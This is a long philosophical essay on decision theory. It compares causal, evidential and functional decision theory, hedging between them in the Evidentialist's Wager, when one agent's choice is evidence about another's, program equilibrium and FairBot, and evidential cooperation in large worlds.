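CDT fails this test in some cases that involve copies or predictors. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes one. Tonight Omega will make nineteen exact copies of a woman. Tomorrow she and the copies will each choose, without communicating, between adding $2,000 to each of the others' payouts and adding $5,000 to their own. She follows CDT and cares only about her own money. By tomorrow she won't be able to affect what the copies do, so she will take the $5,000. The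 copies will do the same, so she will get only $5,000. If all twenty chose the other option, she would get 19 × $2,000 = $38,000.

Tonight, though, the copies don't exist yet, and they will inherit any change she makes to herself. Omega has left her a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. If she follows CDT, she should read it and make herself someone who gives. To avoid repeating this before every such game, she can adopt a general rule of always doing what she would tonight have committed herself to doing.

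The new rule oddly makes her treat two otherwise identical games differently depending on when she rewrote herself. She cooperates with copies that Omega creates after tonight, because her commitment causes theirs. But if Omega made the copies yesterday, tonight's commitment can't affect them, and she keeps taking the $5,000.

A causal theorist can accept all this and keep her theory. According to *Realism and Rationality*, academic philosophers usually present CDT as a claim about which acts a person should choose, which is different from an algorithm for choosing them. If she were asked what to install in an AI that can't modify itself and will keep facing predictors, she would apply CDT to the act of installation, and so wouldn't recommend an algorithm that always picks the act CDT favours.

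The test also depends heavily on the world the agent expects to live in. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes demons who punish anyone who applies a particular decision theory. Such a demon could target any theory, and that theory's followers would then have reason to give it up. Similarly, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that "winning" gives very little guidance about which norms of rationality to adopt unless we add substantive assumptions.

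Values often pass this test too. A woman who wants there to be more music will usually want to keep wanting it, since she will make less music if she stops caring. So knowing that she would keep something doesn't tell us whether it is a value or part of her decision rule.

### Where is it in the mind, and does that matter?

We could instead look inside the agent. A program might store its credences in one file and its utilities in another, and use a third piece of code to turn them into choices. If we can replace one file and the rest still works, the parts are separate in a clear sense.

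Beliefs and values may be harder to separate in animals. Two readers of *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* discuss a dog that barks, gets prodded with a hot poker and stops barking. One says that the dog's values haven't changed, because it already disliked pain and has now learned that barking leads to it. The other thinks the prod probably just weakened the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking. If so, nothing in the brain corresponds to a belief about barking that is separate from a dislike of it.

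Another comment on the same essay suggests why people might have a real division where dogs don't. If two people start from similar priors and trust each other, one can tell the other her conclusions without passing on all the evidence. Evolution may therefore have favoured people who shared a prior as far as possible and differed mainly in their values. This is speculation, but if it is right, the parts of a person's mind that she can usefully pass on to strangers should be fairly separate from the parts she can't.

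The reader who credits the dog with beliefs says it is enough that the dog behaves as an agent with beliefs and values would, however it is wired. Nobody, he says, expects to find a utility function by cutting open an animal. His test is different because it draws the line wherever that gives the simplest account of what the agent does. Knowing only that an animal likes food and sex and dislikes being hit lets us predict a good deal of its behavior.

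His opponent replies that the dog barks too quickly to have weighed any probabilities, and that a model of its neural shortcuts would better predict the dog's mistakes. So which account is simpler depends on how many of those mistakes we want to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that simplicity alone doesn't rule out silly ways of dividing an agent into values and a method of pursuing them.

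### Four disputed items

| | Attitude to risk | Supposition rule | Self-locating credences | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can evidence correct it?** | No | No | In part | Only if she updates |
| **Does it bind everyone?** | Only if everyone must maximise expected utility | Yes | Yes, as a rule of belief | Only if there is a single rational prior |
| **Would she keep it?** | Yes, for judging whole plans | Not if she follows CDT and expects predictors | Only if it suits her supposition rule | Yes, as it stands when she rewrites herself |
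| **Is it a separate part of her?** | Rule if she weights every gamble the same way, value if she dreads particular outcomes | Rule if she supposes in the same way about everything | Belief if she also uses it to make forecasts | Belief if she also uses it to make forecasts |
| **What is the simplest account?** | Rule, if she is cautious about everything | Rule | Often no answer | Belief, if her utilities then stay the same in every state |

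The tests come closest to agreeing about the supposition rule. Causal and evidential theorists have the same evidence about Newcomb's boxes, and each side thinks its own rule is right for everybody. To make one rule imitate the other, we would have to change the agent's utilities whenever the predictor's accuracy changes, so the simplest account keeps the utilities fixed. Only the rewriting test disagrees, and only if we think the right rule for choosing acts must also be the best rule to have.

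They disagree much more about the other three. Before one of Allais's tickets is drawn, the woman who squares probabilities wants to commit herself to taking the million. To do that, she would keep her attitude to risk and give up only her habit of deciding afresh. So her caution survives rewriting, but evidence can't correct it, and it may not bind anyone else.

Sleeping Beauty can learn from evidence that it is Monday, but she can't learn from more runs of the experiment whether her starting credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3. If she is a thirder who follows EDT, on Sunday she will want to stop her later self from paying 4/5 for a ticket. She can do this by changing either her credence or her supposition rule, but she can't tell from Sunday's plan which of them was wrong.

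An agent who updates lets evidence override her prior. But if she can rewrite herself before Omega tosses his coin, she has reason to fix the credences she has at that moment and judge later choices by them. Oesterheld notes that a follower of CDT would do this only if Omega hasn't yet studied her, whereas many non-causal theorists would do it whenever they don't know how the coin landed. Once she has rewritten herself, evidence no longer corrects those credences when she deals with Omega, so by the evidence test they stop counting as beliefs.

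### Three uses of decision theory

The tests differ partly because people want different things from decision theory. In the book that Buchak reviewed, José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three uses: guiding one's own choices, assessing whether someone else chose well, and explaining and predicting what someone else does. He argues that no version of the theory suits more than one of them.

A decision theory needs an account of utility. If utilities only summarise a person's choices, they can help her keep those choices consistent, but they can't explain why she made them. If they measure how good the outcomes really are, we can use them to assess her, but she can't use them to decide, because she can act only on what she believes to be good.

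The theory also has to say when two outcomes are the same. Frederic Schick describes a surgeon whose patient is a murderer. The surgeon gives one utility to "the patient lives" and another to "the murderer lives", although these are the same event. We have to know which description he has in mind to predict what he will do, but we may want to insist that there is only one outcome when we assess him.

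Bermúdez finds a similar conflict over time. Suppose a woman would like to spend the evening in a bar without drinking, but knows she will want a drink once she is there. At the bar, only her preferences at that moment can motivate her. But when we assess or predict her behaviour, we treat her as one person who made a plan earlier and may or may not keep it.

He then argues that the uses depend on each other, so a theory that can't serve all of them can't serve any. For example, he thinks we may hold people to a theory only because they can deliberate with it. Buchak is not convinced, because we can criticise somebody for overlooking an option even though no decision theory could have helped her notice it. If Buchak is right, we can use different versions of the theory for different purposes, and may have to draw the line between rule and values in different places.

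The right test depends on why we want to draw the line, as the man who won't fly shows. While he is choosing, it makes no difference to him whether we call his caution a value or part of his decision rule. A friend deciding whether to argue with him needs to know if his caution could be a mistake, so she should ask which rules everyone ought to follow. An airline that wants to predict how many tickets it will sell needs only the simplest account that predicts people's choices well. Someone who wants to know whether distant strangers decide as she does is also making a prediction. Knowing how those strangers ought to decide will help her only if they tend to decide that way, so she has more reason to ask how their minds work.

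### Betting on a decision theory

People have beliefs about decision rules, even if a decision rule isn't a belief. A philosopher can think that CDT is probably right and still have doubts because clever colleagues disagree with her. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, concludes that an altruist in that position should usually act as EDT recommends.

The argument starts with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box contains ten doses or none. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The evidential expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and that of taking both is 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives. Taking one box is therefore better by 8.8 lives if evidential decision theory is right, while taking both is better by one life if causal decision theory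 is right.

Suppose her credence in EDT is only 0.01. If she weights each theory's difference by her credence in that theory, she gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of one box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of both, so she should take both.

But the future may contain very many people, some of whom reason as she does and will face similar choices. She cares as much about the lives they could save as about those she could save herself. Suppose her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point. According to EDT, each such person adds 0.088 lives to the case for one box, while according to CDT they add nothing, because she has no effect on what they do. With 1,025 of them the two sides balance exactly, and with more she should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues mention an estimate that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

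This wouldn't work for someone who wanted only her own cure, because she wouldn't value what strangers find in their boxes. It also assumes that more people choose as she does than choose the opposite. If most did the opposite, a follower of EDT would take both boxes, because that would be evidence that they were taking one. And if the universe is infinite, infinitely many people get the cure whichever she chooses, so she can't just add up the lives saved. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing expected value within larger and larger regions around her, which still favours one box. They admit that this conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better than another with the same people if some are better off and nobody is worse off.

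### Should she hedge at all?

The Wager assumes that she should take account of a theory she thinks is probably wrong. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two examples. In the first, if she takes only an opaque box and leaves behind a stick of gum, she gets excellent evidence that the box contains a million doses of the cure. In the second, if she takes only the opaque box, she leaves behind a million doses and gets excellent evidence that the box contains a million doses and a stick of gum. Many people want to take one box in the first example and both in the second, although EDT favours one box each time and CDT favours both. Hedging would explain this, because only the stick of gum is at stake according to CDT in the first example and according to EDT in the second.

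They also imagine that a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that gives completely convincing arguments for the correct decision theory. It costs $5 to read. She would do better to save the $5 and take both boxes if CDT is right, or save it and take one if EDT is right. Yet with lives at stake, it seems reckless not to buy the book.

But she needs some way of deciding how to hedge, and she can be unsure about that too. Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, she follows the decision theory she has most credence in, whatever the stakes. Here that is CDT, so she would take both boxes. If she gives some credence to this rule and some to hedging, she needs a further rule for choosing between them, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that somebody can solve it. The assumption matters because if she thinks at every level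 that she should go with her favourite theory, she never hedges.

Weighting each theory's stakes by her credence is also a form of expected value, so it builds in an attitude to risk. Suppose she squares probabilities, and treats taking one box as a gamble that saves extra lives if EDT is right and loses one life if CDT is right. Her credence of 0.01 in EDT then gets a weight of 0.0001. She would need about 113,500 people to correlate with her, while someone who uses expected value would need 1,025. If there are 10¹⁶ people in the future, that many may well correlate with her. But she still has to take a position on risk before she can work out how to hedge between CDT and EDT.

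### Comparing the stakes

The claim that more is at stake for EDT makes sense only if we can measure both theories on one scale. This is notoriously hard for moral theories. If someone is torn between a theory that requires pushing one man off a bridge to save five others and a theory that forbids it, neither theory provides a way to compare the importance of their verdicts.

MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. A decision theory tells a person how to act on her values, not what to value, so she should use the same utilities for both CDT and EDT. An altruist who measures value by counting lives, for example, has a scale before she considers any decision theory. For a person whose utilities come only from her preferences, they appeal to Joyce's representation theorem. CDT and EDT can differ on what follows from supposing an act, but they give the same result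 when she supposes only something that is certain to be true. Her preferences on that supposition are enough to fix one set of utilities for both theories.

Somebody might object that this method is biased towards EDT. Similarly, if we compared a moral theory that cares about total welfare with one that cares about average welfare by letting them count equally in a world with one person, the total view would have more at stake in every larger world, so anyone who hedged between them would nearly always follow it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their method doesn't always favour EDT. Suppose a woman can take $10,000 for charity as well as an opaque box that may contain $20,000, with the same 99 per cent accurate predictor. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and will give it to a cause that undoes the charity's work. According to CDT, she gains $10,000 by taking both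 boxes. According to EDT, she gains $9,600 by taking only the opaque box, but she should expect her twin to do the same, which costs the charity $4,800 and leaves EDT with only $4,800 at stake.

The reply shows that the method isn't rigged, though the comparison still depends on keeping the decision rule separate from values. If we said instead that a follower of CDT values only what she brings about, she and a follower of EDT would care about different things, and we would need a new way to compare them. The Wager is most persuasive to someone who knows what she wants independently of how she decides, such as an altruist who wants as many people as possible to survive.

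### What is she unsure about?

Realists about decision theory think that there is a fact about what a person should do. Two theorists can therefore agree about who gets rich, what causes what and what is evidence for what, and still disagree about what a person should do. On this view, a philosopher with a credence of 0.99 in CDT is 99 per cent confident that CDT is right about that fact. Her credence behaves like a belief in most ways, except that no observation of boxes or predictors could correct it. *Realism and Rationality* is sympathetic to realism but concedes that such facts would be strange. It is also hard to explain why evolution would have given us reliable intuitions about them.

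Anti-realists think there is no fact about which decision theory is best. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares arguing about the best decision theory to arguing about the best programming language, and lists eight things that "better" could mean. In Newcomb's problem, if we imagine that a miracle changes a person's act at the last moment, the predictor can't have foreseen it, so she does better by taking both boxes. If we instead compare people who actually take one box with people who actually take both, the first group does better. We can also ask which theory it would be best to adopt, or to program into somebody else. The essay argues that there is nothing left to disagree about once we have said exactly what we mean.

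One can reply that a person facing the boxes still has to choose, and that she can't learn from a list of meanings which one to care about. *Realism and Rationality* adds that anti-realism seems to undermine itself, because if there are no facts about what we should believe, it can't be true that we should believe anti-realism.

If the anti-realists are right, the altruist has no credence in CDT to put into the Wager. Andrew Sepielli has suggested that an anti-realist can have attitudes with a similar structure. Instead of being very confident that an act is slightly wrong, she could strongly favour blaming people slightly for it. But degrees of favouring don't obviously obey the laws of probability, so it isn't clear that she can multiply them by numbers of lives.

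MacAskill and colleagues report another way of combining the theories, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1993. He suggested that CDT and EDT both have real force, and that an agent's weights for them should reflect how much force each has, not how likely each is to be correct. If her weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the calculation is the same as before, and 1,026 people like her are still enough to make her take one box. When she comes across the book from the year 10,000, she should pay the $5 if 0.01 is her credence that EDT is the one correct theory, but if both theories have force and she already knows how much, she would learn nothing she needs from the book.

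## What must two agents share for one's choice to be evidence about the other's?

The altruist in *The Evidentialist's Wager* needs a reason to think her choice is evidence about what a thousand or more strangers will do. She can most easily find one if the strangers are exact copies of her.

Suppose a woman and her copy play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Their brains work deterministically, and they see and hear exactly the same things, so they must make the same choice, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. The woman therefore gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. The usual argument for defecting, that 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0, relies on outcomes of 4 and 0 that neither player can get.

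In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, a follower of CDT still defects, but followers of EDT and FDT cooperate. Real strangers aren't copies, so it matters to followers of EDT and FDT how strong the link between two agents' choices must be, and how different the agents can be before that link is lost.

### A threshold for cooperating

Oesterheld adapts a game that Hofstadter published in 1983. Hofstadter sends 20 people the same letter, and each replies "C" to cooperate or "D" to defect, without contacting the others. Cooperating adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while defecting adds $5 to the player's own payoff. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

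| | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $38 | $0 |
| She defects | $43 | $5 |

Let p be the average probability that each of the others cooperates if she does, and q the average probability that each cooperates if she defects. For a follower of EDT, cooperating is worth 19 × 2 × p = 38p, and defecting is worth 38q + 5. She should cooperate if

p − q > 5/38 ≈ 0.13

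So her cooperating has to raise the others' chance of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points on average. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, she expects $22.80 from cooperating and $24 from defecting, so she defects. If q is 0.4, she expects only $20.20 from defecting, so she cooperates. She should cooperate even if she thinks most of the others will defect whatever she does, as when p is 0.2 and q is 0.05.

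The threshold applies to the average, so some players can be entirely unlike her. If ten of the 19 would choose the same way whatever she did, she needs an average difference of about 28 points across the other nine.

The threshold falls as the number of players grows. With n players it is 5/(2(n − 1)), which is about 83 percentage points for four players and a quarter of a point for 1,001. Oesterheld relies on this when he applies the argument to a very large universe. If a player's own cooperation raises her estimate of the chance that each of a billion distant agents cooperates by one percentage point, she should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

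### Reasons and ignorance

Hofstadter writes in his letter that he chose the players for their rationality. He compares them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. If reasoning leads one player to "C", it should lead all of them there. This assumes that they all reason and that only one answer is rational. A follower of CDT can accept both assumptions and predict that every rational player will defect. So an argument from shared rationality may convince her that everyone will choose alike without giving her a reason to cooperate.

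Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar ways of thinking. The players can differ in ways that don't affect their reasoning. For example, one may have forgotten a childhood memory or be better at basketball, or one may get the letter in Times New Roman and another in Arial. It matters much more whether they act for the same reasons. Someone who acts only because of a certain consideration learns nothing from her choice about people who don't care about it. A woman who cooperates because she accepts Hofstadter's argument shouldn't expect 19 people who make fun of it to cooperate too.

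This also means that a player can't exempt himself by name and still expect the others to cooperate. Suppose a player called Dennis decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no special interest in Dennis, so if his reason is that he would like everyone except himself to cooperate, he should expect a player called Dana to make an exception for Dana.

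The players must also have some uncertainty about each other's choices, which Oesterheld sums up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In another of his examples, a woman is about to post a card marked "C" when a postal worker stops her. He and his colleagues have become almost perfect at predicting the replies, and he tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now adds almost nothing to what she knows about them. Cooperating would get her about $2 and defecting about $7, so she switches to defecting. She would also switch if he had said that all 19 would cooperate, because defecting would then get her $43 instead of $38. The postal workers give every player such a prediction, so nearly everyone defects.

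The players could have protected themselves by committing to cooperate before they heard anything. An updateless player behaves as if she had made that commitment. For her, the link is between her policy and the others' policies, and the postal worker's news doesn't remove it.

### Same function, different inputs

Followers of FDT look for a more exact kind of similarity. *Functional Decision Theory* gives their rule as

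FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's credences, x for what she has observed, and V for the utility of the outcome. G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. "Argmax" means she picks the act, a, with the highest expected utility. To evaluate an act, she finds the variable in her model that represents the output of her own decision procedure and sets it to that act. She then recalculates everything that depends on that variable in G and leaves everything else unchanged.

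The variable she changes is the output of FDT on her particular inputs, which are her credences P, her graph G and her observations x. If her twin follows FDT with the same inputs, his choice is the same variable, so it changes with hers. If any of his inputs differ, his choice is a different variable, and changing hers affects his only if G links the two.

Taken literally, then, two players who read Hofstadter's letter in different fonts are computing different things. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, with an act for each possible observation. That would take care of the font, but P and G would still be inputs, and no two people have exactly the same credences. (V is part of the model too, so different values are also different inputs, whether or not they affect how anybody decides.)

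The formula alone therefore guarantees a link only between agents who match perfectly, and any other link has to come from the graph G. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a follower of FDT needs a graph in which the prediction depends on her decision procedure. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, how to build such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

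One way to include more agents is to compare smaller functions. Nate Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, says that a predictor could well contain a person's decision algorithm for a simple problem, even though it doesn't contain the whole person. Similarly, two players in the donation game might share a way of handling that game and little else. This is plausible, but we would still have to say which of a person's beliefs belong to the smaller function.

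Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT leads to a certain act in one problem may assume that the acts it leads to in other problems stay the same. If she may, a trivial difference between two people's problems could be enough to make their choices unconnected. If she may not, she will sometimes have to choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

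Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to treat too many choices as linked. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children. A follower of EDT who takes his own existence into account wouldn't reason like this, because he already knows that his father had a child, so his own choice gives him no further evidence about his father's. A follower of FDT still treats the choices as linked as long as he and his father run the same function.

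These questions arise because FDT relies on impossible suppositions. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that Newcomb's opaque box contains a round square. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also treats the need for a theory of such suppositions as a main challenge for FDT.

### Is there a fact about who runs the same algorithm?

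In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares treat all implementations of the same function as giving the same result for logical rather than causal reasons. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which physical systems implement the same function.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is just like it, except that it shows a minus sign when the first doesn't and omits it when the first does. Asked for 6288 + 1048, the first displays 7336 and the second −7336. If the minus sign means the same thing in the foreign country as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the two run different algorithms. If a minus sign there marks a positive number, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical objects,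 and that any claim about their algorithms depends on how we read their displays. Whether a player and her distant counterpart run the same algorithm would depend on interpretation in the same way.

One answer is that FDT doesn't need the two systems to be identical. If 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, both calculators would display something different, whatever the minus sign means. This seems right about the calculators. But MacAskill expects the same problem for any account of when algorithms are similar, or of when the output of one depends on another, because such an account must still specify which algorithm each system is running.

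He adds that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under some interpretation, a follower of FDT would have to suppose that the economy would be different if she chose differently. We could exclude such interpretations on the ground that, to read FDT's choices off the movements of an economy, we would probably have to calculate the choices ourselves and build them into the interpretation. That rules out the most far-fetched cases, but it doesn't help us decide whether a person who reasons carefully and a stranger who reasons in roughly the same way are running the same algorithm.

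A reply posted under MacAskill's essay says that other decision theories face similar problems. For example, EDT is hard to apply to an agent that is a computer program and can prove too much about its own actions. Even if that is right, FDT still needs a way to tell which systems match.

A follower of EDT counts any similarity that makes her choice informative, even if the two agents don't run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Nobody in this example is running anybody else's algorithm, and on the most natural reading of FDT the connection is merely statistical, so an agent should ignore it. Similarly, suppose that all 20 players in the donation game are Scottish, and that one of them has no idea how cooperative Scots are. If she follows EDT, her choice gives her some evidence about the others,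 but it may not be enough to reach 13 points. If she already knows how inclined she is to cooperate, her choice may give her no further evidence.

### The same choice in different positions

So far the players have had the same options. Two agents in different parts of a universe probably won't, so it isn't obvious which act of one corresponds to which act of the other.

In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden gives an example in which Alice can pay $1 to make Bob $5 richer, while Bob can send Alice as much money as he likes. Each has to act before seeing what the other does. Finnveden's solution is to count deciding by a particular method as an act. An agent using the method looks for a joint plan that everyone using it expects to be better than just pursuing their own values, and then does her part. If several plans qualify, she looks for one that is fair and easy for the others to find too.

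Suppose Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to use the method if she does, and Bob thinks the same about Alice. If the plan is for Bob to transfer $t, Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1, which is positive if t is more than 2. Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − t, which is positive if t is less than 2.50. Any transfer between $2 and $2.50 would therefore suit them both. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each of them an expected gain of about 17 cents.

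If the link were only 40 points, Alice would need more than $2.50 and Bob would be willing to give less than $2, so there would be no deal. In general, when one side can scale its contribution up or down, some deal benefits both if

c_AB × c_BA × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1

Here c_AB is how much more likely Alice thinks Bob is to take part if she does than if she doesn't, and c_BA is the same for Bob's view of Alice. Each gains g from the other's contribution and loses l by making their own. If c_AB and c_BA are both 50 percentage points, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25. If both are 40 points, it is 0.8.

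In the donation game, a player who cooperates bears only her own sacrifice. If she cares about what happens everywhere, she also has to count the sacrifices of other agents who share her values, because they are likely to make the same choice. Finnveden imagines many agents like Alice, who want paperclips and can make six staples in place of one paperclip, and many like Bob, who want staples and can make one paperclip in place of one staple. Each agent's choice shifts her credence that another agent will cooperate by 10 percentage points if that agent is of the other kind, and by 20 if it is of her own kind.

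Suppose there are a million agents like Alice and a million like Bob. If Alice gives up a paperclip to make six staples, she should expect 200,000 others like her to do the same, together giving up 200,000 paperclips. She should also expect 100,000 more agents like Bob to make paperclips for her, so she gains only if each of them makes more than two. Bob should expect 600,000 extra staples if he takes part, but he should also expect agents like him to give up 200,000 staples for each paperclip that each of them makes, so he will agree to make fewer than three. A deal is therefore possible between two and three. If there were only one Alice and one Bob, links of 10 percentage points would be far too weak for a deal. With a million of each, a deal depends on how strongly an agent's choice is linked to the choices of the other kind of agent compared with those of its own kind.

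Finnveden thinks that agents in very different positions could share the choice to use such a method, because the argument for it doesn't refer to anyone's circumstances. The drawback is that they could also share a narrower method. In another of his examples, two players each have a button that gives the other $3 but costs the presser and a third player $1 each. The third player has a button that costs her $1 and gives the other two $1 each. Any player can also give money to any other.

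If only the first two people press, each of them gains $2 and the third loses $2. If all three press, they gain only $3 in total, so the first two can't each get at least $2 unless the third ends up worse off than if nobody had pressed. The first two therefore have a reason to cooperate only with each other, and each can expect the other to notice this. We can know that three people think alike without knowing whether they will settle on "help everyone who reasons like this" or "help those who are useful to me".

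### Good Twins and Evil Twins

Even if two agents start with the same method, their choices can stop being evidence about each other once they learn different things. Suppose an altruist facing Newcomb's boxes believes that many distant agents reason just as she does. Some are Good Twins, who share her values, and the rest are Evil Twins, who want the opposite. Assume for now that this difference doesn't affect how they reason. If she thinks the two kinds are equally common, her taking one box is good news about the Good Twins and equally bad news about the Evil Twins, so the distant agents give her no reason to prefer either choice.

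She could investigate which kind is more common. Suppose people with her values make up 60 per cent of the total. All the others investigate too. Those who share her values learn that they are in the majority, and the rest learn that they are in the minority.

A member of the minority would now like everybody to take both boxes, because this would cost her opponents more than her allies. But her taking both boxes would no longer be evidence that the majority will do the same, because they have learned that they are in the majority. Her choice is evidence only about others who learned that they were in the minority, and they share her values. So she takes one box, and the majority do too, for the same reason.

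The result is similar if the investigation goes wrong a tenth of the time. Out of every 100 agents, 58 conclude that they are in the majority, 54 of them correctly, and 42 conclude that they are in the minority, 36 of them correctly. Whatever an agent concludes, most of those who reached the same conclusion share her values. An updateless agent would have chosen a plan for both findings before she investigated, so the findings wouldn't separate her from the others.

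Evil Twins choose alike but want opposite things. An agent might also worry about people who tend to choose the opposite of what she does, whatever they want. Oesterheld thinks such people must be rare. Learning that one randomly selected agent cooperates would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. There is also a mathematical limit, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. In a group of 20, the average covariance between two members' choices can be at most a nineteenth as large in the negative direction as in the positive.

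### Whose estimate of the link?

Whether one agent's choice is evidence about another's depends on what the agent doesn't know, as well as on what the two agents are like. Two programs might have each other's code but be unable to work out in advance what the other will do. If one finds that their codes have a similar structure, it can reasonably raise its credence that they will choose alike. An observer who could run both programs would already know what each was going to do, so neither choice would give her any further evidence about the other.

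This matters because careful agents with the same evidence can disagree about the link. People's credences in rain tend to converge because they find out each day whether it rained. Credences about links get much less correction. Suppose two players in the donation game both put p at 0.6, but one puts q at 0.4 and the other at 0.5. The first cooperates and the second defects. The first can check her estimate of p by seeing how many others cooperated, but she doesn't find out what they would have done if she had defected. The second can check only q. They could play for years, predict what actually happens equally well, and still disagree about whether to cooperate.

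A long record may not help either. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same decision every time, their decisions would be uncorrelated in the record, because neither agent's decision ever varied.

Two agents may therefore fail to cooperate even though both want to. One might decide against a commitment because she expects the other to respond badly to it. If he would have responded well, neither finds out. They could learn more by sometimes cooperating at random, but this might disrupt an arrangement that was working. As in Newcomb's problem, the results of random choices may also be a poor guide to the results of considered ones.

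It is hard to see how anyone sensible could deny that the choices of exact copies are linked. Agents who have had to predict many complicated programs might also converge on similar ways of predicting them, and therefore on similar estimates of how strongly two programs are linked. How far they would converge is an open question, and it matters most for distant strangers, who can't compare their estimates.

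### Programs that read each other

Agents who can inspect each other have less need to guess what the other will do. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considers players who each submit a computer program that plays for them and can read the other program's code. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting something else, because the other's program would then defect. Even a follower of CDT will submit this program if she expects the other player to, since her submission affects what his program does. But the two texts must match exactly, so an extra space in one of them makes both programs defect.

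*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) replaces the matching texts with a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. The two programs can have different code, provided that each can reason about the other.

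The agents in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) need less access. They see a single number that measures how different they are, and each can adopt a rule such as "cooperate if the difference is small enough". If one agent switches to a rule that exploits the other, the number goes up and the other defects. The paper proves that agents can cooperate on this basis and shows in experiments that simple machine-learning methods can learn to do so.

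In all three cases, one agent gets information about the other before they act. Strangers in distant parts of the universe have no code to read or number to look at, so they have to estimate from general knowledge how agents like them tend to decide.

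## Do agents with different values decide alike enough to cooperate?

Oesterheld's proposal for cooperating with such strangers now goes by the name of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). On this proposal, an agent should help the values of distant agents who decide as she does, because her doing so is evidence that they will help hers. The argument has six steps:

1. The universe is large enough to contain very many agents whom we can never observe or affect.
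2. Some of them decide in much the same way as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
3. What agents value does not strongly affect how they decide, so many of those who decide as we do want different things.
4. Agents can often do much more for somebody else's values than for their own at the same cost.
5. If we help other values whenever this is cheap, we should expect more of these agents to help ours, and we should expect to gain more from their help than we give up.
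6. That expectation is a reason to help them.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, says that somebody who doubts step 1 can still focus on the case where it is true, because her choice is then evidence about many more agents. Followers of CDT reject step 6. Followers of FDT would like to accept it, but *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to objections, reports Sylvester Kollin's point that FDT may not support such broad cooperation.

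People who accept all the other steps can still disagree about step 3. If an agent's choices are linked only to those of agents who share her values, then when she promotes other values, she learns only that her allies are also spending their resources on somebody else's goals.

### How much separation does ECL need?

Oesterheld imagines a woman who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where very little is left. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a flourishing society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. In another world, somebody who cares only about art and interesting things already has plenty of both, but could relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. Each would get more of what they value if both promoted the other's values.

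The example of the music-lovers and garden-lovers can show how closely linked two such groups must be. Suppose there are a million of each, all in distant places, and each person can produce either 1 unit of what she values or 100 units of what the other group values. One music-lover thinks that if she cooperates, each other music-lover is more likely to cooperate by a probability of q, and each garden-lover by r. She should then expect q × 1,000,000 fewer units of music from her own group and r × 1,000,000 × 100 more from the other. The single unit she gives up herself hardly matters. So cooperating gets her more music if r is more than about q/100. If cooperating produced only 2 units instead of 100, r would have to be more than about q/2.

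| Link to music-lovers (q) | Link to garden-lovers (r) | Music given up | Music gained, at 100 units per act | Music gained, at 2 units per act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 points | 200,000 | 20,000,000 | 400,000 |
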